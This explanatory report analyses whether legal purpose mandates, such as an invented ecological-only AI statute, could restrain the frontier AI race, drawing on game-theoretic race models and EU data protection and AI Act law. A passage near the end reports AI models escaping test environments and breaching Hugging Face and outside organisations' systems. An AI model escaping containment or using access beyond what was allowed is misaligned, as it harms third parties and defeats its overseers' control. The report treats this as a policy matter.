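# Legal purpose mandates for AI and whether they restrain the race for frontier capability

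## What a purpose mandate is and what it would have to do

A purpose mandate is a legal rule that ties the development, funding or use of a technology to a stated goal, such as public benefit, ecological repair or peaceful use. The purpose clause is the sentence in a charter, statute, treaty, grant or contract that states this goal. Governments have long written such rules for nuclear power and public research money, and some people now want them for artificial intelligence (AI).

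A separate question is whether a purpose mandate could also restrain the companies competing to build the most capable AI. This question became pressing in 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Most of the measures under discussion limit how capable AI may become, or how quickly, whereas a purpose mandate limits what people may build it for.

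The clause can sit in several kinds of document, one of which is a company's charter. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic registered as one. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes articles of association for an AI company that go much further. They would forbid any part in weapons development, commit half of net profits to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, and require a yearly outside audit of whether the company had kept to its purpose.

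A law can also limit funding to a purpose. In 1969 the US Congress forbade the Department of Defense to pay for research without a direct relationship to a military function. A treaty can limit states to a purpose. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but may not build bombs. Licences and contracts usually apply later, once there is something to sell. A use restriction is a licence or contract term that forbids certain uses of a finished product, such as military use of an AI model. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, lists such terms among the things that can cause problems for a business relying on someone else's model.

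Governments also pursue purposes without forbidding anything. Mission-oriented innovation policy organises research and investment around a concrete social goal; the usual example is the Moon landing. It tries to change the direction of innovation, meaning which problems researchers work on and which techniques they develop, rather than its speed.

### Purpose rules and capability rules

A capability rule regulates models by what they can do, or by a measurable proxy such as the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 (2025) uses this proxy. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of such models must publish reports and disclose serious incidents, whatever they built the model for. SB 53 doesn't cap training computation, but *An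 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would also ban research towards superintelligence while leaving today's applications available. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build its own successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes similar Californian bills from November 2026, which propose emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

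Regulators like to base capability rules on computing power and model size because both are easy to define and measure, but both are poor proxies for the harms that arise in particular applications (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). Developers can also get round a limit on training by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A purpose rule has roughly the opposite problem, because it addresses what people care about but nobody has an instrument that measures purpose.

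### The capability race and dual use

A capability race is competition in which each developer speeds up, or cuts safeguards, because rivals might get ahead. If one firm slows down, the reasoning goes, another will press on. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the companies all end up investing less in safety than they would like, and their relative positions barely change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. It paired people who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. However, one anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected developers to hold back for fear of an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the backlash that would follow.

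The prize for arriving first drives the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier modelling in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. A purpose mandate that changes neither the prize nor the rivals competing for it leaves that incentive as weak as before.

The competitors are the frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late November 2026 the frontier was largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta and others behind them, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). In China, by contrast, dozens of firms build competitive models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares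 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considered a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in such a race.

All these companies compete over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. This generality comes from their training. As Wang and colleagues explain, the builder of a language model hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to fill the gaps. The exercise isn't aimed at any particular application, but to do it well the model forms an internal representation of language that later serves for drafting contracts, writing software or answering questions about chemistry. Someone else can then adapt the model to a special use without knowing how the original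 builder made it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the initial training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer has therefore already paid for a great deal of general ability by the time anyone has to settle on a purpose.

These models are therefore dual use, meaning they can serve both permitted purposes and forbidden or harmful ones. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models' scientific skill would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities is likewise useful to both defenders and attackers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the patches.

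### What a mandate might do

Suppose a legislature enacts a purpose mandate while a developer is planning a large training run. If the developer cancels the run, the mandate has stopped work. If the run goes ahead a year later or with fewer chips, because approval took time or investors lost interest, the mandate has slowed work. If the developer moves the same staff and machines to a different problem, the mandate has redirected work. If the developer goes ahead as planned but rewrites the paperwork so that the run appears to fit the required purpose, the developer has relabelled the work.

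Stopping and slowing act on the race directly, but the effect of redirection is harder to judge. A laboratory that gives up chatbots for a specialised model of ocean currents has left the race, while one that gives up office software for automated science may run faster in it, since automated science demands at least as much general ability. Relabelling adds legal costs and changes nothing else, but outsiders can mistake it for redirection because the press release is the same. Telling the two apart requires knowing what data the staff gather, what tests they train towards, and what they would have built without the rule.

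Restrained work may also move to another organisation, funder or country (displacement). A researcher who loses a public grant may find private money, engineers may leave for a competitor the rule doesn't cover, or a firm may relocate to a country with looser law, which Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. Anyone who counts only the projects the rule covers will record displaced work as stopped.

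### Four questions, and a law for ecological AI

Whether a given mandate would restrain a race depends largely on four questions:

- Is the purpose specific enough to forbid anything?
- Can someone enforce it?
- Does it bind the rivals too?
- Can people serve the permitted purpose without the general capability?

We can try them out on an invented statute that bans AI development except for ecological ends, meaning the protection or repair of the climate, land, water and living species.

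**Specificity.** The ecological law's purpose is already narrower than the industry's usual language. Google DeepMind's stated aim, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), is that AI "benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". It is hard to name a product that this aim excludes. The ecological law plainly forbids some things, such as a system built only to place advertisements, but it is less clear whether it forbids a frontier general-purpose model.

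A developer's lawyers could argue that climate science is an ecological end, and that California's legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that advances in foundation models (the statute's term for general-purpose models) could benefit climate science and wildfire forecasting. Climate scientists digest a vast literature, maintain large and ageing simulation programs, check numerical methods and design instruments, so a model that helps with all of this has to be general. The lawyers could add that a more capable model helps more, citing achievements that Genewein and colleagues list, including the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and seawater. Since the climate is deteriorating, they would conclude, the law favours training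 the next frontier model soon.

Parts of this are weak. A proof that the equations can break down does not improve a rainfall forecast, and Genewein and colleagues themselves warn that even superintelligence might not be able to restore the climate and biodiversity to pre-industrial levels. But compliance with the statute depends on what the developer is aiming at, not on whether it will succeed, and a court would find it hard to call the stated aim false.

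Stricter wording would help. The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether developers could stretch that exemption, or a neighbouring one, to cover AI they use only in-house. It concludes that the wording allows some carve-outs but hardly supports a total exclusion. If the ecological law included the word "sole", a developer could not train a model for climate science and then sell it to banks. This limit would restrain developers because it would reduce the reward for building the model.

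**Enforcement.** An inspector could not tell a model's purpose from its training run, because a climate assistant and a stock-trading assistant can begin with the same chips and the same text from the internet. SB 53 makes frontier developers publish the intended uses of each new model, but a developer can easily write "climate research." European data protection law goes further by requiring whoever controls personal data to state the purposes of processing and be able to demonstrate compliance. Even there, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), purpose limitation fits AI practice poorly, because developers assemble training data for purposes that nobody specified at collection. Evaluators with inside access are probably the best hope. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to check safety commitments, and they could use the same access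 to compare a declared purpose with internal plans. They could also measure what share of a model's running time goes to ecological work, but by then the capability would already exist.

**Rivals.** An American ecological law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at home but not Alibaba, ByteDance or Meituan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is much harder beyond the borders of a single state. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low through any slowdown would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is likely necessary. If regulators read a purpose mandate's ecological clause strictly, they give developers a reason to leave, which leads to displacement, while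 a loose reading lets developers stay and relabel their work.

**Need for the general capability.** Much ecological work does not require a frontier model. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and only forecasts the weather. A legislature could permit tools of that kind and forbid general-purpose models with little loss to forecasting. Other work, such as searching the literature or repairing old simulation code, does benefit from a general assistant. For that work, the developer should have to show that the models already on sale are not good enough and that a more capable one would be. A regulator could not demand this under the purpose clause alone, because a better model also serves the ecological purpose. The legislature would have to add the requirement, perhaps by confining ecological work to models that already exist. Scher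 and colleagues' treaty takes nearly that approach, keeping current applications and halting further advance by limiting training compute.

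## Formal models: when limiting purposes would slow a race

A purpose mandate might restrain developers by shrinking the reward for winning the race. Game theorists and economists have modeled how competitors respond to changes in the reward or in the number of competitors. None of these models includes a purpose mandate, but a real one would have to work through factors that they do include.

### Teams, safety and enmity

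*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

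If the winning team's AI works, that team gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, represents how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and cutting corners gains little.

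In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. If the enmity between the teams is e, letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The follower can instead overtake the leader by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. It has no reason to do this as long as s − Δ is at most (1 − e)s, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

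Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk, which is e − e²/3 for two such teams when μ = 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to more teams and to teams that know less.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
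| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

### A mandate that shrinks the prize

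The following numbers for mandates are illustrative calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, not published results. They assume full information, μ = 1 and, unless stated otherwise, an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose a mandate cuts the winner's reward from 1 to 0.8 and leaves the loser's at 0.5. The follower then gains less by undercutting the leader, and the two teams behave as if enmity had fallen to 0.375 (1 − 0.5/0.8). The risk drops from 42% to 33%. If the mandate halves the winner's reward, winning is no better than losing and the risk falls to zero.

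However, a law that confined the AI to ecological work would also reduce the losers' 0.5, which stands for whatever they gain from a rival's working AI, such as new medicines or a growing economy. If the winner and losers each lose a fifth of their payoff, nobody's behaviour changes and the risk stays at 42%. If the winner keeps 0.8 while the losers drop to 0.3, the mandate raises effective enmity to 0.625 and the risk to 49%. At full enmity, the most hostile case, the losers already get nothing, so cutting the prize makes no difference unless it is abolished.

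*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The pledge makes the race safer because losers also value the good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If both teams pledged half, as the articles of association described in Section 1 would require, and each considered the other's donations only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the risk would fall from 42% to 25%. If they thought the donations were wasted, the risk would stay at 42%.

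In the paper's base case, two firms gain by pledging the entire prize if they rate the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. They gain more from the pledge as the race becomes more dangerous. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce it.

### A mandate that removes teams

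A mandate that drove out three of five teams would lower the average risk from 67% to 42%, but in a particular race the effect depends on which team leaves. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the leader is 0.4 ahead and the risk is 20%. If the middle team leaves, the lead grows to 0.5, which is enough for the leader to adopt full safety. If the weakest leaves, nothing changes. If the leader leaves, the remaining two are only 0.1 apart and the risk rises to 80%. A purpose clause that applies first to the most general models is likely to affect the leader.

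Reducing the number of teams can also make the remaining ones more hostile, which can raise the risk. The risk is 53% with three firms at enmity 0.5 and 56% with two national champions at 0.75. Having fewer teams can also raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. At μ = 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

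### A mandate that binds one team

An American ecological law would bind some competitors and not others. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7 and the follower 0.5, so that the risk of disaster is 60%, and compliance lowers a team's capability by 0.1. Binding only the follower widens the gap and lowers the risk to 40%, while binding only the leader narrows the gap and raises the risk to 80%. If compliance lowers the leader's capability by 0.2, the teams are level and disaster is certain. Binding the leader reduces the risk only if the burden is very large. If it lowers the leader's capability by 0.6, for example, the unbound team wins with a lead of 0.4 and the risk falls to 20%.

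Displacement has the same effect as a compliance cost. If engineers leave the bound leader and take 0.05 of its capability to the follower, the gap halves and the risk is again 80%.

On average, such a law would do slightly better than these examples suggest. At full enmity, placing a burden of 0.2 on one of two teams at random widens the average gap between them and lowers the risk from 67% to 63%. But the United States leads China only narrowly, which is close to the bad case, where a mild burden falls on a narrow leader.

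If a legal safety rule had instead required the same leader to take full precautions, the follower would have won with a safety level just under 0.8, which means a risk of about 20%. The follower can take more precautions when it knows the leader isn't skimping on safety. A purpose clause doesn't give it that assurance unless the clause comes with safety duties.

### Adding a clock

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, somebody always builds the AI, so the model can show less corner-cutting but never a delay. Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes time. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and safety knowledge builds up with each month of delay. In the base case, three racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research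 and take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI better than any human scientist, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Change | Share of computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| The commercial prize is a quarter of what is at stake, not half | 8% | 49% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Two laboratories race, not three | 11% | 53% |
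| One laboratory slows to the common pace | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 0.06% | 6% |

Here, a smaller prize would help slow the race, but a prize that didn't depend on when a developer finished would help far more. A mandate could attempt this through government purchasing. If a government bought ecological AI based on its measured results, with no bonus for being first, developers would have less reason to hurry than if it taxed the winner. The government would have to be a very large customer, since developers' other customers would still reward speed.

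With one laboratory bound, the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. If one of three laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down a little when the prize is more than three times what each laboratory is worth without it, and speed up when it is less. A mandate that shrank the prize and bound only one laboratory could therefore lead the others to speed up. RAND similarly concludes from its own race model that incentives will favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms built on a shared understanding of the risks.

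The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much by speeding up. The same would hold for a mandate that developers satisfied by relabelling.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about acting alone. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a firm that credibly commits to caution induces its competitors to slow down as well. They also find that, under some conditions, firms race to build AI even though it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it takes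 part, so it may as well try to win. Making the prize less attractive may therefore not make firms leave the race. When there are few firms, extra resources bring AI sooner but also increase safety, so a mandate that drives away investors could delay AI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster from outrunning safety research is low, the firms race. If the risk is high, there is an equilibrium in which they keep pace with safety research, and racing at full speed from every position is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and keeping pace are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

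A mandate that made progress less profitable could move firms into that middle range. Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and that the risk is constant once firms are past the safe level. Pacing then becomes possible at a risk of 0.5. If the mandate reduces the return on a firm's own progress from 2 to 1.5, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.25. The firms would still have to trust each other enough to choose pacing.

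Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas ignorance of capabilities is safest in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival to cut corners but not to punish it for speeding up. Real developers release AI systems every few months and react to each other, so the newer model is the better guide on this point. It suggests that a mandate's inspectors might do more good than its purpose clause, provided that rivals learn what the inspectors find.

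### Developers who copy each other

In evolutionary models, developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating a best response. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of developers who race in pairs through a series of development steps. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed s but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Each step earns a small income, and finishing first earns a large prize.

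In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the prize arrives sooner when everyone is unsafe. Developers as a group are then better off than if everyone were safe, unless the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%.

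Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where developers cut corners and are all worse off for it. Above 78% they are careful anyway. Below 33% regulation does harm because it slows development that is worth the risk. When the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, Han and colleagues find cases in which regulators should encourage risk-taking. They measure welfare by developers' average gains, not the public's, so "harm" here means only harm to developers.

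Neither threshold depends much on the size of the prize. With the paper's standard values and a 50% chance that unsafe work is detected at any step, halving the prize lowers the upper threshold only from 77% to 76%, and cutting it by 96% lowers the threshold to 59%. This matches the full-enmity case in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a safe developer who loses gets no share of the winner's prize. A mandate that only trims profits would do very little in such a race.

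Binding a few developers looks more promising when some have more connections than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on networks in which a few hubs compete with many other developers. In a short race, when the best-connected developers were made to always act safely, much of the population did too. In a long race, one such developer among a thousand was usually enough, even when the risk was low and faster work would have been better for all. The advantage of these networks nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's gains by its number of connections, so it depends on hubs gaining more because they have more connections.

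It also depends on neighbours copying a careful hub rather than taking its customers. The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence of copying. Its 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, but raising the maximum risk of a private setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. If developers behave similarly, a mandate that threatens each of them with a heavier penalty will restrain them less than one that changes what they see their rivals do. However, the experimenters did not plan the analysis of opponents' behaviour in advance, and never varied the prize or the number of competitors.

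### Paying developers to work on other ends

A government could also fund ecological work without restricting frontier AI development. Economists have found reasons to think that markets put too much effort into the most profitable problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this in a model with two researchers and two problems. A researcher who joins a crowded problem gets part of their chance of success by reducing the chances of those already working on it, and doesn't take that loss into account.

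Suppose a frontier problem is worth 100 and an ecological one 60. One researcher solves either problem with probability 50%, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 75%. If two researchers both choose the frontier problem, the expected value is 75, or 37.5 each. If they split up, the total is 80, with 50 from the frontier problem and 30 from the ecological one. But the researcher who switched to the ecological problem would expect only 30 instead of 37.5, so both stay on the frontier problem.

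Adding more than 15 to the ecological reward would persuade one of the researchers to move. If the frontier problem were worth 1,000, the government would have to add more than 690. The subsidy needed to redirect a developer thus rises with the prize it gives up, even before counting what it costs scientists to change fields. Once one researcher has left, the other's expected reward at the frontier also rises from 37.5 to 50. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed number of researchers, so nobody fills the vacant place. In AI, another firm probably would, because many are close behind the leaders.

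A ban on frontier work would send both researchers to ecology, where they would crowd each other and produce an expected 45. That is worse than leaving them alone, unless the frontier work does more than 30 in uncounted damage. The models of AI races are about this kind of damage. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, treats uncounted harms and differences in profit margins as reasons why research goes in the wrong direction. He finds suggestive evidence of substantial distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy, and large gains from correcting them. This supports paying for energy research whether or not it slows the AI race.

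In an abstract reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus argue that an efficient innovation policy must account for inventions that nobody ends up making. Ordinary patents and prizes ignore these inventions and can leave society worse off than no policy at all. A legislature that favours ecological AI would likewise have to guess what the work it discourages would have produced.

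An ecological prize might even intensify the race. In the contest model of *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), a prize for an intermediate achievement raises the quality of research. If a developer wins the ecological prize by training a better general model, the prize has funded frontier capability.

### The assumptions that matter most

All the race models measure capability on a single scale, so a team in them cannot be good at climate science and bad at writing software. Only evidence about AI itself can show whether the permitted purpose requires the forbidden capability. If ecological work needs a frontier model, a mandate does little to change the prize or the number of teams, and the calculations above show little effect. If specialised models are enough, the mandate can remove a team or most of its reward.

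The value of slowing down also rests partly on Gan's assumption that safety researchers learn something every month. Without that learning, laboratories would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule, since more months would only add exposure to dangerous systems. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest for the prize accounts for 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it, compared with 65% at a starting risk of 75%. A mandate aimed at the prize would then leave more than half of the problem in place, because each laboratory would still bear only part of the danger it creates.

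## Legal analysis: can a general-purpose model be bound to a purpose?

The race models are built on the assumption that a law can shrink a developer's reward or keep the developer out of the race. A purpose mandate can do this only if a regulator can tell which AI models serve the permitted purpose. European lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem in data protection law.

### Purpose limitation for data

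Purpose limitation goes back at least to 1973, when a set of American privacy principles held that people should be able to stop organisations from reusing information about them for a new purpose without their consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever collects personal data must choose a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose by the time of collection and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with it. For example, a clinic that collects addresses to send out appointments can't sell them to a furniture shop.

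*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, calls the GDPR's purpose limitation rule "rather toothless" in practice. An organisation that wants to reuse data judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and it can skip that step if it obtains consent. The GDPR also presumes that scientific research is compatible with the data's original purpose, and it does not apply to anonymised data. Firms often want to reuse purchase histories or loyalty-card records for predictions, according to *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, by Funta and Kohlenz.

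Training weakens purpose limitation further, because the numbers a model learns (its parameters, or weights) don't usually count as personal data. The original purpose therefore lapses once the data have been used to train a model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write in the 2025 version of their paper that purpose limitation is often impossible to enforce with today's powerful models.

### Extending the rule to trained models

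Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, explain their remedy with an imaginary research group at a public university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and medical records, and the group trains a model that detects depression or anxiety from speech. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on calls to its telephone hotline. The GDPR covers this use because the insurer is inferring the health of identifiable callers, but callers who refuse consent may not get insurance. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Either way, data that patients gave to improve psychiatric care ends up harming people who contributed none of it.

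Under the proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Before training on a dataset, a developer would have to prove what those purposes were. The insurer could then neither buy the hospital's model nor build its own from the recordings.

The procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer traces where the training data came from, states the model's purpose and checks that the two are compatible.
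2. The developer assesses what else people could do with the model, including things it doesn't intend.
3. If any of those uses would be high-risk, the developer registers the model and its purpose with a supervisory authority, which keeps a public database.
4. Anyone who later uses, modifies or passes on the model must keep to the stated purpose.
5. A developer who wants to publish the weights of a registered model needs the authority's permission. The authority can require "hosted access" instead, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and admits only users whose purposes fit.

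Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to prevent harmful reuse and control the power that comes with owning a model that can guess private facts about anyone. They are not trying to slow a race. They expect their rule to help research, because patients would volunteer data more readily if they trusted researchers to use it only for its intended purpose.

Applied to a frontier model, however, the rule about datasets could prohibit far more than Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier intend. People wrote the text on the internet to sell houses, mourn relatives, explain chemistry and much else, and no developer could prove that its model's purpose fits each page. A strict court would have to forbid all training on web text, even for ecological ends, while a lenient one might accept "helping people with written work" as the purpose, which excludes almost nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier seem to expect leniency, since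 they say exceptionally large models will regularly need to register, which presupposes that developers may train them.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies ordinary AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system for ranking job applicants is high-risk, for example, while one for sorting holiday photographs isn't. If the provider changes a high-risk system's intended purpose, the system needs a new assessment. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that a provider writes the documents that determine its system's classification and could claim a harmless purpose to avoid the stricter rules. They want a supervisory authority to decide the purpose based on the system's likely uses.

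This method did not suit ChatGPT, which came out while legislators were still negotiating. A model that can rank applicants, sort photographs and write software has no single intended use to classify. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks competently, and it presumes a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses a systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains.

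Wang and colleagues argue that legislators had few alternatives. Hiring, lending and tenant-screening systems all help to make decisions about people, so the same rules on fairness and explanation suit them. A general-purpose model can produce children's stories, legal drafts and computer code, which raise different concerns and share only the model's technical properties. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating each use instead. That is a sensible way to prevent biased hiring, but it does little to restrain a capability race, because rules on use start to apply after the developer has trained the model.

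### When the stated purpose is research

The AI Act does rely on purpose in its research exemptions. One covers models that serve only scientific research, and another covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which looks at medical AI, lists ways a developer might exploit the blurred boundary. The developer could deploy the system offshore, split a model across several systems, or feed live data into what it calls a simulation.

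In 2026 the exemption caused a dispute that did not depend on anyone suspecting bad faith. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August, sent the companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's first such requests asked, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

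Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the answers Euronews received. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell added that it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission likened the Hugging Face case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

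*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. OpenAI's own technical report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January and thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

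Testing is a genuine and desirable purpose, but the models still harmed outsiders. The official's answer therefore depends on where the model went, not on why the developer was running it. The exemption also matters for the race, because developers train and test their next models before they sell them. If Scannell is right, the Act does not cover the stage at which they compete for capability. An ecological law with a similar exemption would let a developer train any model, as long as it called the work research and delayed the sale.

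### Permitting narrow AI and forbidding the rest

Some proposals would leave specialised AI alone and forbid or discourage the most powerful general systems. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most dangerous systems are those that combine high capability, wide generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. Under its proposal, developers of such systems would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm the systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care. In some cases, the developers' leaders would face criminal charges.

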